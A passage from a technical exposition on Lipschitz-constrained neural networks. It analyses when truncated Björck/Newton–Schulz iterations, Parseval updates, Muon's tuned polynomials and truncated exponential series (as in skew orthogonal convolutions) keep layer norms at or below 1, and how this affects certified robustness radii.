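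One of the easily computed norm bounds that Anil and colleagues list is √(mn) times the largest absolute entry, for a matrix with m rows and n columns. For the matrix A, this bound is 1.6, while the true norm is 1.1. Dividing A by 1.6 gives singular values of 0.6875 and 0.3125, which three steps raise to 0.999 and 0.823. Without the division, three steps give 1.000 and 0.975. Both sequences have the same limit, but after three steps they give different layers.

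If the bound is c times the true norm, small singular values start c times smaller, which adds about ln c / ln 1.5 steps. This hardly matters for a 2 × 2 matrix, but easily computed bounds become looser as the matrix grows. A typical 512 × 512 matrix of independent normal entries with variance 1/512 has a spectral norm of about 2. The table shows how three bounds affect the number of steps for such a matrix.

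| Upper bound on the norm | Ratio to the true norm | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | about 11 | 6 |
| √(mn) times the largest absolute entry | about 50 | 10 |
| √n times the largest column sum of absolute values | over 200 | 13 |

If the program runs only 15 steps, the last bound uses up almost all of them just to undo the division.

Anil and colleagues therefore recommend dividing by the spectral norm itself, which brings the singular values closer to 1 from the start. Li and colleagues estimate the norm with power iteration. For an n × n matrix, the number of multiplications grows as n² for a power iteration and as n³ for a Björck step. At n = 512, ten power iterations take about a fiftieth of the multiplications in one order-1 Björck step, so a good estimate of the norm takes much less computation than the steps it saves.

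Because power iteration can underestimate the norm, the largest singular value may still be above 1 after the division. The order-1 iteration still converges if this value is below √3, so the estimate must exceed 58% of the true norm. An estimate that is too low can therefore make the iteration diverge, while a loose upper bound only slows it down.

### The same iteration under other names

Parseval networks, an earlier design that keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal, use the update

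W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

Anil and colleagues point out that with β = ½ this is one order-1 Björck step. Brau and colleagues make the same connection through the orthogonality penalty. The gradient of ¼‖WᵀW − I‖_F² is W(WᵀW − I), so a gradient step of size ½ changes W to W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). With the right step size, penalizing the residual and projecting onto the orthogonal matrices can therefore be the same computation.

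In practice, Parseval networks use a far smaller step size, and Anil and colleagues give β = 0.0003 as a common choice. Each update then multiplies a small singular value by only about 1.0003. For a singular value near 1, each update multiplies the error by about 1 − 2β, or 0.9994, so 50 updates remove about 3% of the error and halving it takes more than a thousand. With β = ½, this factor is zero, which leaves only a much smaller error, roughly proportional to the square of the previous one.

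The two methods also apply the update in different places. A Parseval network applies it to the stored weights after each training step, so the correction competes with the gradient of the classification loss. Anil and colleagues warn that large gradients can leave the weights far from orthogonal, particularly if training stops early. Their method runs the iteration inside the layer and computes gradients through it, so the optimizer can change A freely while the layer always uses the orthogonalized result.

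Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) approaches the polar factor through the inverse square root. Brau and colleagues list its map as θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2), where θ is the matrix of free parameters, and LOT applies this map to a convolution in the frequency domain. It computes the inverse square root with a coupled Newton iteration, which updates two matrices together. Starting from Y₀ = AᵀA and Z₀ = I, each step computes

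T = ½(3I − ZₖYₖ), Yₖ₊₁ = YₖT, Zₖ₊₁ = TZₖ.

Yₖ approaches the square root of AᵀA, and Zₖ approaches its inverse square root. To compare this with the Björck iteration, let Xₖ = AZₖ. All the matrices in the coupled iteration are polynomials in AᵀA, so they are symmetric and can change places in a product. It follows that Yₖ = AᵀAZₖ and ZₖYₖ = XₖᵀXₖ, and therefore

Xₖ₊₁ = AZₖT = ½Xₖ(3I − XₖᵀXₖ).

The Newton–Schulz step is the same as the order-1 Björck step. With the same initial scale, the two methods produce the same matrix after every step in exact arithmetic. In floating point, they accumulate different rounding errors.

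### Published step counts

Anil and colleagues found that about 15 order-1 steps usually came close to an orthogonal matrix, but repeating this throughout the training of wide layers took too much computation, so they ran only two or three steps at a time until the end of training. In the 2 × 2 example, three steps bring the smaller singular value to 0.975, but they would raise a singular value of 0.1 only to 0.33. Two or three steps therefore enforce orthogonality only loosely unless A is already close to orthogonal.

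For runs of only a few steps, Anil and colleagues describe a way to apply the iteration to a vector without forming the resulting matrix. Each step uses the previous one three times, so k steps need on the order of 3ᵏ matrix-vector products. For a 1000 × 1000 matrix, their implementation was about 54 times as fast as full matrix multiplication at three steps and about eight times as fast at five, but roughly 14 times slower at ten.

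The 20 steps that Li and colleagues ran were also of order 1. Training their larger CIFAR-10 network took 0.138 seconds per iteration with orthogonal convolutions and 0.041 seconds with ordinary ones. The extra time includes constructing the convolutions as well as running the Björck steps. This extra computation isn't needed after training, once the program has stored the final matrices.

These step counts come from particular 2019 experiments and do not guarantee a given accuracy. Twenty steps are plenty if the smallest singular value starts at 0.1 but far too few if it starts at 10⁻⁵. A fixed count is also harder to interpret if the paper does not state the order and the initial scaling. Measuring how far the final matrix is from orthonormal gives the accuracy directly.

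More recent settings may come from a different use of the same iteration. Muon, an optimizer for training large language models, applies a few Newton–Schulz steps to the momentum (a running average of the gradients) and uses the result to update the weights. Li and Tsuchiya analyse a version with the order-2 polynomial and report that other versions use empirically tuned or optimized polynomials. The weights do not have to become orthogonal, and no robustness certificate depends on them.

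Stopping early can even help an optimizer. The exact polar factor sends every positive singular value to 1, so its output jumps when a singular value moves away from 0. A finite number of steps replaces the jump with a steep but continuous rise. Li and Tsuchiya prove that this smoothing lets their version of Muon converge on problems where the exact polar factor may fail. Their result concerns optimization, so a step count that works well in Muon may still be too low for a certified layer.

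### Extra steps after training change the network

If a network is trained with three Björck steps and evaluated with 15, its parameters stay the same but its weight matrices change. After three steps, a singular value that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.975, and one that starts at 0.1 reaches only 0.33. After 15 steps, both are almost exactly 1. The network therefore computes different scores, so its margins and predictions can differ.

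Small changes in the matrices can greatly affect a certificate. Consider ten layers with spectral norms of at most 1, no biases, and activations that are 1-Lipschitz and send zero to zero. If the extra steps change each matrix by 0.025 in spectral norm, the vector of scores can move by up to 0.25 times the length of the input. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length of about 30, so the bound is about 7.5. A certificate at radius 36/255 needs a margin of only 0.20. The actual movement is usually much smaller than the bound, but the bound is too loose to certify the new network from the old margins.

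The certifier therefore has to run the final network on every test image to recompute the margins, and take the norm bounds from the same stored matrices. Combining margins from the three-step network with norms from the 15-step network does not give a valid certificate for either network.

Anil and colleagues found that increasing the number of steps towards the end of training did not hurt classification performance. Increasing it during training also lets the parameters adjust to the new matrices. If the extra steps are added only after training, accuracy and certified accuracy both need to be measured again, because either can rise or fall.

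## Whether stopping early can push the norm above 1

Stopping the Björck iteration after a few steps leaves some singular values below 1, but only values above 1 can invalidate a certificate. In exact arithmetic, a single order-1 step brings the spectral norm to 1 or below if it starts at 2 or below, and further steps keep it there. Even orders guarantee this only if the starting norm is at most 1. Some related iterations, including the one in the Muon optimizer, can raise singular values well above 1.

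### No order overshoots from below

One step of order p sends a singular value s to

f(s) = s(1 + c₁q + c₂q² + … + cₚqᵖ),

where q = 1 − s² and cⱼ = (2j)!/(4ʲ(j!)²). The derivative shows whether this can exceed 1. Since q changes at the rate −2s and s² = 1 − q, the coefficient of qʲ in f′(s) is

(2j + 1)cⱼ − 2(j + 1)cⱼ₊₁

for every j below p. Consecutive coefficients of the series satisfy 2(j + 1)cⱼ₊₁ = (2j + 1)cⱼ, so all these terms are zero. Only the term in qᵖ remains, because the series stops there and nothing cancels it:

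f′(s) = C(1 − s²)ᵖ, with C = (2p + 1)cₚ.

C is positive for every order (3/2 for order 1, 15/8 for order 2 and 35/16 for order 3). The derivative is therefore positive between 0 and 1, and f increases from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. A singular value that starts in this range stays in it after any number of steps.

Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization*, prove the same result more directly. For s between 0 and 1, the series in brackets sums to 1/s and has no negative terms. Stopping it early therefore gives a factor between 1 and 1/s, so the new singular value lies between s and 1. Their proof also covers programs that change the order between steps.

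Therefore, if a program first divides the matrix by a true upper bound on its norm, the layer's norm is at most 1 after any number of steps of any order.

### Odd and even orders above 1

If s is slightly above 1, then 1 − s² is negative, so the sign of the derivative depends on whether the order p is odd or even. If p is odd, the derivative is negative, so f peaks at 1 when s = 1 and then falls. If p is even, the derivative is positive, so f keeps rising and the output stays above 1.

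For example, one step takes a singular value of 1.1 to 0.985 at order 1, 1.0027 at order 2 and 0.9995 at order 3.

The excess at order 2 shrinks quickly, because each step turns a value of 1 + δ into about 1 + 2.5δ³. An excess of 0.0027 falls to about 5·10⁻⁸ after a second step and to 3·10⁻²² after a third, which is far smaller than ordinary rounding errors. The excess from an even order therefore matters in practice only if the program runs very few steps or the starting value is far above 1. A starting value of 1.5 is still 1.08 after three steps.

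The table compares how much excess each order tolerates in a full-rank matrix.

| Order | Largest starting norm that one step always brings to 1 or below | The iteration reaches the polar factor from starting norms below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | √3, or about 1.73 |
| 2 | 1 | √(7/3), or about 1.53 |
| 3 | about 1.68 | about 1.59 |

At order 2, a singular value of √(7/3) stays where it is, and anything larger grows without limit.

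### Why order 1 tolerates a norm of 2

The order-1 map is f(s) = s(3 − s²)/2. Writing s = 2x turns it into

3x − 4x³ = −T₃(x),

where T₃(x) = 4x³ − 3x is the third Chebyshev polynomial. Its defining property is T₃(cos θ) = cos 3θ. Every x between 0 and 1 is the cosine of some angle, and no cosine is larger than 1 in size, so f(s) lies between −1 and 1 whenever s is at most 2. Beyond x = 1, T₃ rises above 1. One order-1 step therefore gives a norm of at most 1 exactly when the starting norm is at most 2.

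The residual shows the same thing for the whole matrix at once. If E = WᵀW − I before the step, the residual after it is

−¼E²(3I − E).

E² has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does 3I − E if the norm of W is at most 2. The new residual then has no positive eigenvalue, as a certificate with K = 1 requires. For a wide matrix, the same formula holds with WWᵀ − I as the residual.

The certificate is valid if the starting norm is at most 2, but the iteration reaches the polar factor only if that norm is below √3. One step takes a singular value of 1.9 to −0.58, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz, although further steps lead to a different orthogonal matrix.

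### Errors in the initial scale

This tolerance matters because power iteration never overestimates the norm, since each estimate is the length ‖Av‖ for some unit vector v. Dividing A by the estimate therefore gives a matrix whose norm is at least 1, and equals 1 only if the estimate is exact.

For a typical 512 × 512 matrix with independent normally distributed entries, random-matrix theory predicts that the estimate will be about 3% too low after ten rounds from a random starting vector, so the rescaled matrix will have a norm of about 1.03. One order-1 step lowers this to 0.9986. The step would fail to bring the layer within the bound only if the estimate were less than half the true norm.

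Spectral normalization has no such step after the division, so the whole error remains in the layer's norm. Thirty layers, each with a norm of 1.03, give a bound of about 2.4 on the network's Lipschitz constant. A certifier that assumed a bound of 1 would report radii 2.4 times as large as the proof supports.

A program can reduce the error by keeping its vector from one training step to the next, so that the rounds add up across steps while the weights change slowly. Prach and Lampert note that GloRo's iterative procedure can be split between training steps in this way. A certificate still needs either a proven upper bound or a step that accounts for the remaining error.

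### Iterations that leave values above 1

The update in Parseval networks looks almost identical to an order-1 step, but its smaller step size β removes the protection. It sends s to s + βs(1 − s²), and subtracting 1 gives

(s − 1)(1 − βs(s + 1)).

With β = 0.0003, the second factor is positive for every s up to about 57, so a singular value above 1 in that range stays above 1 after any number of updates. A value that starts at 1.1 is still 1.097 after 50 updates and 1.051 after a thousand.

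A step size β above ½ can raise a singular value from below 1 to above 1. With β = 0.75, for example, 0.9 becomes 1.028. Only β = ½, the order-1 Björck step, maps values slightly below and slightly above 1 to at most 1.

Polynomials with other coefficients can also overshoot. The map

g(s) = 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵

sends 1 to 1 and doubles small singular values at each step, so it looks like a good alternative to order 2. It satisfies

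g(s) − 1 = ½(s − 1)²(s³ + 2s² − 2),

and the last factor is positive for s above about 0.839. Every value above that point, apart from 1 itself, therefore lands above 1. The peak for starting values up to 1 is 1.0018, at s = 0.894. Another step reduces an excess of this size to about 0.0000015, but smaller singular values may reach the peak at that same step. The worst case over all matrices therefore does not improve with more steps.

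Muon's usual polynomial overshoots much further:

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

The map reaches 1.2023 at a singular value of s = 0.555, and it does not leave 1 unchanged. If the starting matrix is already orthogonal, all its singular values go through 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and 0.70 in five steps. They do not converge with more steps. The map's only positive fixed point below 1.2 is 0.868, and a small deviation from it grows by a factor of about 1.6 at each step. Roy and Chakraborty prove that if the starting values are at most 1, no value exceeds 1.2024 during the five steps.

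The next table gives the largest singular value that each method can produce. The first two columns of results assume a starting norm of at most 1. The next two assume at most 1.1, which can happen when the norm is underestimated by 9%. The last column gives the bound K for 30 layers that each reach the maximum in the previous column.

| Method | Start up to 1: one step | Start up to 1: five steps | Start up to 1.1: one step | Start up to 1.1: five steps | K for 30 layers |
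|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No iteration | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 17.4 |
| Björck, order 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Björck, order 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0027 | 1 + less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | 1.000 |
| Parseval, β = 0.0003 | 1 | 1 | 1.0999 | 1.0997 | 17.3 |
| Quintic (2, −1.5, 0.5) | 1.0018 | 1.0018 | 1.0088 | 1.0018 | 1.054 |
| Muon's quintic | 1.2023 | 1.2023 | 1.2023 | 1.2023 | 251 |

When the claimed radius is 36/255, the proven radius is 34.2/255 with the quintic (2, −1.5, 0.5) but only 0.14/255 with Muon's quintic. An ordinary matrix can produce Muon's worst case, because a singular value that starts at about 0.0041 reaches the peak at the fifth step, and large matrices often have singular values of that size after scaling.

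### Tuned polynomials in optimizers and in layers

Muon's overshoot is harmless within Muon itself because it changes only the size of the weight updates. Li and Tan (2026), in *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations*, prove that the gradient converges using only bounds on how much the polynomial amplifies each singular value, and they point out that the singular values need not end up close to 1. Roy and Chakraborty's training guarantee likewise needs only a norm of at most 5/4 and enough alignment between the update and the momentum.

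The tuned coefficients raise small singular values much faster than the classical ones. Roy and Chakraborty prove that five tuned steps bring every singular value of 1/400 or more to at least 0.68. For five classical steps, they guarantee this only for values of 1/7 or more at order 1, and 1/19 or more at order 2.

*FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) also applies Newton–Schulz iterations directly to weights. It orthogonalizes a network's weights after training on one set of data and before training on the next, to help the network keep learning. It divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm and uses the classical order-1 coefficients, 1.5 and −0.5, so a fully connected layer's weight matrix has a norm of at most 1 immediately afterwards. The method is not meant for certification, and the bound would not hold through later training, which is unconstrained. But *FIRE* shows that a method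 for weights need not use Muon's coefficients, even though the procedure is called Newton–Schulz in both fields.

A designer who wants the speed of the tuned polynomial could use it first and finish with order-1 steps. Five tuned steps leave a norm of at most 1.2024, which is below the limit of 2, so the next order-1 step brings it to 1 or below. Three order-1 steps raise every singular value that started above 1/400 to at least 0.998. The combination takes 21 matrix products, while the order-1 iteration alone needs 34 to raise a singular value of 1/400 to 0.997. These figures assume exact arithmetic and don't show how well a network with such layers would train.

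Dividing the tuned result by 1.2024 would also restore the bound, but it would leave some singular values as low as 0.57. Roy and Chakraborty compared the two kinds of map on 59 momentum matrices saved during training. They measured how well each result aligned with its input, relative to the result's spectral norm, on a scale where the exact polar factor scores 1. The median was 0.764 for five tuned steps and 0.860 for five classical order-1 steps. By this measure, the classical map is better for a certified layer, whose norm is fixed at 1.

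### Whether the iteration must run to convergence

Prach and Lampert compare methods for building Lipschitz networks and mark several of the methods' formal guarantees as only partly fulfilled. Their reason is that "internal methods would have to be run to convergence". Convergence is necessary for some of these methods but not for others, because the methods differ in which computation they stop early.

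| Method | Computation that stops early | Can stopping early break the Lipschitz bound in exact arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | Power iteration | Yes, because the estimated norm is too low |
| LCC, which rescales matrices whose norm exceeds a threshold | Estimate of the norm | Yes, if the estimate is too low |
| GloRo | Power iteration | Yes, because the computed constant is too low |
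| GroupSort, the networks of Anil and colleagues | Björck iteration | No, if the starting norm is at most 1, or at most 2 with order-1 steps |
| ONI, which multiplies a matrix V by (VVᵀ)^(−1/2) | Newton's method for the inverse square root | No, under the order-1 conditions, if each step uses only multiplication |
| Skew orthogonal convolution | Exponential series | Yes, by an amount that a separate error bound limits |

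For ONI, the usual multiplication-only Newton step replaces an estimate B of the inverse square root of VVᵀ with ½B(3I − B²VVᵀ). If B starts at I, the product BV follows the order-1 Björck iteration exactly, as in LOT.

The same comparison lists BCOP, the orthogonal convolution of Li and colleagues, as having an unconditional guarantee. Yet Brau and colleagues list BCOP's map as the order-1 Björck iteration stopped after k steps, so the comparison rates GroupSort and BCOP differently even though both rely on a truncated Björck iteration. In exact arithmetic, the unconditional guarantee is correct for the matrices that BCOP orthogonalizes, and it also holds for GroupSort if the program scales its matrices properly. Elsewhere, Prach and Lampert describe the drawback of GroupSort and ONI as a trade-off between approximation quality and the amount of computation. This is more accurate, since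 stopping early makes the matrices less orthogonal without breaking the bound.

Brau and colleagues say that an orthogonality penalty, with only a few steps per weight update, does not strictly limit the Lipschitz constant. This needs a similar qualification. It is true of Parseval networks with β = 0.0003, whose updates cannot bring a norm from above 1 to 1 or below. It is not true of the version that the same tutorial equates with the Björck iteration, which has β = ½ and starts from a norm of at most 1. In that version, the Lipschitz bound holds even when a few steps are not enough to make the weights exactly orthogonal.

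Whether the norm can exceed 1 also depends on the order of the steps. If the program applies the β = ½ step after the gradient step of the classification loss, the stored matrix has a norm of at most 1, provided the norm was 2 or less after the gradient step. If a gradient step comes last, it can push the norm back above 1.

Anil and colleagues call the few Björck steps they run during training a "soft" Lipschitz constraint, but with proper scaling the norm is already at most 1 after the first order-1 step. The steps they add at the end instead raise the smaller singular values toward 1, the most the constraint allows.

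These results assume exact arithmetic. Rounding can lift a singular value slightly above 1 even when the exact iteration would not.

### What early stopping costs

In the safe case, stopping early weakens the gradients during training and shrinks the margins.

The next table gives estimates of how much gradient length is lost for a random 512 × 512 matrix with independent normal entries. The matrix is divided by its exact norm before the order-1 steps begin. The estimates assume that activations preserve length and that the gradient enters each layer in a random direction. The last two columns are averages based on squared lengths.

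| Order-1 steps | Singular values still below 0.9 | Squared length kept by one layer | Length kept after ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 493 of 512 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 240 | 68% | 14% |
| 5 | 112 | 85% | 44% |
| 10 | 15 | 98% | 90% |
| 15 | 2 | 99.7% | 99% |

Three steps leave nearly half of the singular values below 0.9, but fifteen leave only about two. These figures are for matrices at the start of training. Training can move the singular values closer together, and then fewer steps are enough.

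The row with no steps corresponds to spectral normalization, which Anil and colleagues compared with Björck orthonormalization on an artificial task. They chose pairs of probability distributions exactly 1 apart, for which the best 1-Lipschitz function is a cone with slope 1 everywhere, and trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 units to estimate the distance. The networks with Björck layers gave better estimates and needed fewer training iterations, and their advantage grew with the number of input dimensions. Performance on this task depends strongly on preserving gradients, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary classifier.

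The effect on certificates depends on whether the singular values are equally small. Suppose every singular value in thirty layers is 0.99 and the network has MaxMin activations and no biases. Its scores are 0.74 times those of the corresponding orthogonal network. With K = 1, every certified radius is 26% smaller, although both networks have the same decision boundary. The certifier can recover the original radii by using the proven norm of 0.99 for each layer, which lowers K to 0.74.

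Unequal singular values are harder to compensate for. A layer with one singular value of 1 and the rest at 0.9 still has a norm of 1, so the certifier cannot use a smaller K for it. Score differences that depend on the directions scaled by 0.9 shrink, and so do the certified radii. More Björck steps can bring the smaller singular values closer to 1, but the certifier then has to recompute the margins.

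## Truncated exponential series

Stopping the Björck iteration early keeps a layer's norm at or below 1 if the initial scale is right. There is no such general guarantee for layers that use the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix J when the exponential series is truncated. Their norm can be above or below 1, depending on the number of terms and the size of J.

### Rotations from a skew-symmetric matrix

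The main example is skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, introduced for image classifiers. A convolution applies one small filter at every position of an image. Like any linear layer, it amounts to multiplying the input by a matrix. Singla and Feizi take a filter and subtract a copy of it that they have flipped in both spatial directions, with input and output channels swapped. They prove that the matrix J of the resulting filter is skew-symmetric, so Jᵀ = −J. The layer then computes

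exp(J)x = x + Jx + J²x/2! + J³x/3! + …

by applying the filter again and again and adding up the results. If the numbers of input and output channels differ, the program adds channels of zeros to the input or drops some of the output channels. Neither change can raise the norm.

A skew-symmetric matrix J splits the space into perpendicular planes, plus any directions that it sends to zero. In each plane, J turns every vector by a right angle and multiplies its length by that plane's own number θ. The corresponding eigenvalues are iθ and −iθ, and the largest θ is ‖J‖₂. The exponential rotates each plane by θ radians, which preserves lengths, so exp(J) is orthogonal.

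### The error bound and the size of J

Let Sₖ(J) be the sum of the first k terms, from J⁰ to J^(k−1). Singla and Feizi prove that

‖exp(J) − Sₖ(J)‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖₂ᵏ / k!

Because J acts on each plane separately, it is enough to prove this for a single number iθ. Let Rₖ(θ) be what remains of exp(iθ) after subtracting the first k terms of its series. R₀ is exp(iθ) itself, which has modulus 1. For k ≥ 1, Rₖ is zero at θ = 0 and its derivative is i·Rₖ₋₁. Integrating once gives |R₁| ≤ θ, and integrating k times gives |Rₖ| ≤ θᵏ/k!. The argument relies on exp(iθ) having modulus 1, so the theorem holds only for skew-symmetric matrices. For a general matrix, the standard bound has an extra factor of exp(‖J‖₂).

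The bound is useful only if ‖J‖₂ is small. With twelve terms, the bound is 2.4·10⁻⁶ at ‖J‖₂ = 1.8, and doubling the norm multiplies it by 4,096. At θ = 10, the twelve-term sum lengthens vectors by a factor of about 1,700, although the full series would only rotate them.

SOC therefore limits ‖J‖₂ before it computes the series. An earlier theorem by Singla and Feizi uses four matrices, each containing the filter's entries in a different arrangement. For a filter of height h and width w, ‖J‖₂ is at most √(hw) times the smallest of the four spectral norms. Dividing a 3 × 3 filter by that smallest norm gives ‖J‖₂ ≤ 3. Singla and Feizi then multiply the filter by 0.7, which lowers the limit to 2.1. They found that this speeds up training without hurting performance. Forty ordinary convolutional layers, each with a norm of 2.1, would give a bound of 7.74·10¹², but in SOC the limit only restricts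 the rotation angles.

Singla and Feizi measured ‖J‖₂ below 1.8 across their trained networks, which gives an error of 2.42·10⁻⁶ per layer. Singla and colleagues later used this error to derive a Lipschitz constant of 1.0001 for their networks. The theorem guarantees only a bound of 2.1 on ‖J‖₂, which gives an error bound of 1.54·10⁻⁵ per layer and a Lipschitz constant of 1.0006 over forty layers.

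Even the limit of 2.1 depends on the program using the correct norms of the rearranged matrices. If power iteration underestimates them by 3%, the limit rises to about 2.16 and the error bound to 2.2·10⁻⁵.

### On which side of 1 the series stops

The error bound limits the distance between Sₖ(J) and exp(J), but a certificate depends on whether the norm of Sₖ(J) exceeds 1. Following a vector in a single plane shows whether it does. The first term places the vector at (1, 0). Each further term adds a step at a right angle to the one before: up by θ, left by θ²/2, down by θ³/6, right by θ⁴/24, and so on. The path spirals in on (cos θ, sin θ), which lies at distance 1 from the origin.

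If a program truncates the series after the power m, the vector ends at a corner of this path. The corner's distance from the origin is the modulus of the truncated series at iθ, which is also the layer's singular value in that plane. For θ = 1, the path converges to (0.5403, 0.8415).

| Highest power m | Last step | Position | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up 1 | (1, 1) | 1.414 |
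| 2 | left 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 1.118 |
| 3 | down 0.1667 | (0.5, 0.8333) | 0.972 |
| 4 | right 0.0417 | (0.5417, 0.8333) | 0.994 |
| 5 | up 0.0083 | (0.5417, 0.8417) | 1.0009 |
| 6 | left 0.0014 | (0.5403, 0.8417) | 1.0002 |

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, discuss the case m = 1. For a skew-symmetric matrix A, the vector Ax is perpendicular to x, so

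‖x + Ax‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²,

and I + A lengthens every vector that A does not send to zero. Meunier and colleagues describe the Cayley transform, (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2), as an alternative. It multiplies each plane by (1 + iθ/2)/(1 − iθ/2), whose modulus is exactly 1. Trockman and Kolter's layers use this map, which has no series to cut but requires the program to invert a matrix.

For the next four powers, the squared distance works out as follows:

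- m = 2: 1 + θ⁴/4
- m = 3: 1 − θ⁴/12 + θ⁶/36
- m = 4: 1 − θ⁶/72 + θ⁸/576
- m = 5: 1 + θ⁶/360 − θ⁸/960 + θ¹⁰/14400

For m = 3, the distance is at most 1 as long as θ is at most √3 (about 1.73). For m = 4, the bound holds up to θ = 2√2 (about 2.83). For m = 2, the distance exceeds 1 at every positive θ.

The signs follow from the direction of the first omitted step. For m = 3, that step goes right. If θ is below π/2, the full path ends to the right of the origin, so the truncated path stops short of distance 1. For m = 5, the omitted step goes left, so the truncated path ends too far out. When m is even and θ is small, the omitted step is almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the end of the path, so it changes the distance less, and the step after it matters too.

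The directions repeat every four steps, and so does the pattern. For small θ, the distance exceeds 1 when m is 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 or 10, and falls below 1 when m is 3, 4, 7, 8, 11 or 12.

Numerical analysts know this pattern from differential equation solvers, many of which multiply errors by the same polynomials at each step. In *On the absolute stability regions corresponding to partial sums*, Ketcheson, Kocsis and Lóczi (2013) study the complex numbers at which the truncated series has modulus at most 1. They prove that this set contains a half-disc centred at zero, to the left of the imaginary axis, exactly when m leaves a remainder of 0 or 3 on division by 4. *Runge-Kutta methods are stable* (2023) gives half-discs of radius √3 for m = 3 and 2.61 for m = 4. For a layer with m = 4, the limit is 2√2, because the eigenvalues of J all lie on the imaginary axis. The half-disc has a smaller radius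 because it also includes points off the axis.

A series that is safe for small θ can become unsafe for larger θ. For m = 3, 7 and 11, the first missing step goes to the right. Once θ exceeds π/2, the end of the path lies to the left of the origin, so leaving out that step makes the distance from the origin too large. For m = 4, 8 and 12, the first missing step goes up, and the change happens near π instead, when the end of the path drops below the horizontal axis. Later missing steps shift these turning points somewhat. Ketcheson and colleagues prove that safe and unsafe intervals alternate along the imaginary axis, and that their lengths approach π as m grows.

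The next table applies this to every θ up to SOC's limit of 2.1. The last column gives the bound K for 30 layers that all reach the largest singular value.

| Highest power m | Side of 1 for small θ | First crosses 1 at θ = | Singular values for θ up to 2.1 | K for 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above | never | 1 to 2.42 | 3·10¹¹ |
| 3 | below | 1.73 | 0.943 to 1.33 | 4,900 |
| 4 | below | 2.83 | 0.68 to 1 | 1 |
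| 5 | above | 1.86 | 0.980 to 1.0047 | 1.15 |
| 6 | above | never | 1 to 1.034 | 2.7 |
| 7 | below | 1.76 | 0.9998 to 1.0027 | 1.09 |
| 8 | below | 3.40 | 0.998 to 1 | 1 |
| 11 | below | 1.70 | 1 − 6·10⁻⁸ to 1 + 5.5·10⁻⁶ | 1.0002 |
| 12 | below | 3.38 | 1 − 2.3·10⁻⁶ to 1 | 1 |

Adding terms does not always make the certificate safer. A series that stops at m = 4 keeps the norm at 1 or below, although it shrinks some directions by almost a third. Adding two more terms preserves lengths much better but allows a K of 2.7.

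### The term counts in SOC

Singla and Feizi use six terms during training, for speed, and twelve at evaluation. The highest powers are therefore 5 and 11.

With six terms, the layer's norm is above 1 whenever J has a positive θ below 1.86, and it can reach 1.0047, at θ = 1.59. Over 30 layers this gives K = 1.15, which would reduce a claimed radius of 36/255 to 31.2/255. The general error bound is far looser. For ‖J‖₂ = 2.1 it allows an error of 0.119 per layer, which would make K about 29 over the same 30 layers.

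If someone certified the six-term network with K = 1, the 30-layer results of Singla and colleagues suggest that correcting K to 1.15 would lower certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 2.5 percentage points, or about 250 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Singla and Feizi avoid this by using twelve terms for evaluation. As with extra Björck steps, the margins must be computed with the network that uses the longer series.

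With twelve terms, the norm is at most 1 if ‖J‖₂ is below about 1.70. Both the measured maximum of 1.8 and the guaranteed limit of 2.1 are higher, so some layers can exceed 1, but only slightly:

| ‖J‖₂ | Norm of one layer | K for 30 layers | Radius guaranteed when the claim is 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 + 2.2·10⁻⁷ | 1.000007 | 35.9998/255 |
| 2.1 | 1 + 5.5·10⁻⁶ | 1.00016 | 35.994/255 |

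At ‖J‖₂ = 1.8, the excess is about a tenth of the error bound, because most of the error turns the vector instead of lengthening it.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which proposes a layer without iterative approximation, repeats an earlier warning that SOC's finite series may produce layers that are not 1-Lipschitz. The calculation confirms this for twelve terms, but even at ‖J‖₂ = 2.1, the correction would be expected to reduce the number of CIFAR-10 test images certified at 36/255 by less than one.

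A thirteenth term would remove the excess in exact arithmetic. The series would then end at m = 12, which keeps the norm at or below 1 for every θ up to 3.38. The layer would apply its filter twelve times instead of eleven. Another option is to keep twelve terms and multiply the filter by 0.56 instead of 0.7, which limits ‖J‖₂ to 1.68. This would restrict the rotations the layer can represent, so the network would need retraining.

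The range up to 3.38 includes π, and in principle θ never needs to exceed π, because a rotation by θ is the same as a rotation by θ − 2π. Singla and Feizi prove that one can replace any skew-symmetric matrix with one that has the same exponential and a norm of at most π. They caution that the replacement may not be the matrix of a convolution, so a program cannot simply use it in the layer.

Boissin and colleagues combine the powers of the filter into a single larger filter, which a program can compute once and store instead of repeating the series for every input. With a 3 × 3 filter and m = 11, the combined filter is 23 × 23. Truncating the series still causes the same kind of error, but a certifier can now bound the norm of a fixed filter. Boissin and colleagues expect this to be only slightly faster, because convolution software works best with small filters.

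### LipNeXt's truncated updates

*LipNeXt* also truncates an exponential series, but in the optimizer. Each training step multiplies the current matrix X by exp(Δ), where Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix computed from the gradient. Learning rates in large models are around 10⁻³, so Δ is usually small and a few terms are enough. The number of terms depends on the Frobenius norm of Δ. Each θ counts twice in that norm, so no θ can exceed ‖Δ‖_F/√2.

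| ‖Δ‖_F | Highest power m | Largest θ | Singular values of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 2 | 0.035 | 1 to 1 + 2·10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | 3 | 0.177 | 1 − 4·10⁻⁵ to 1 |
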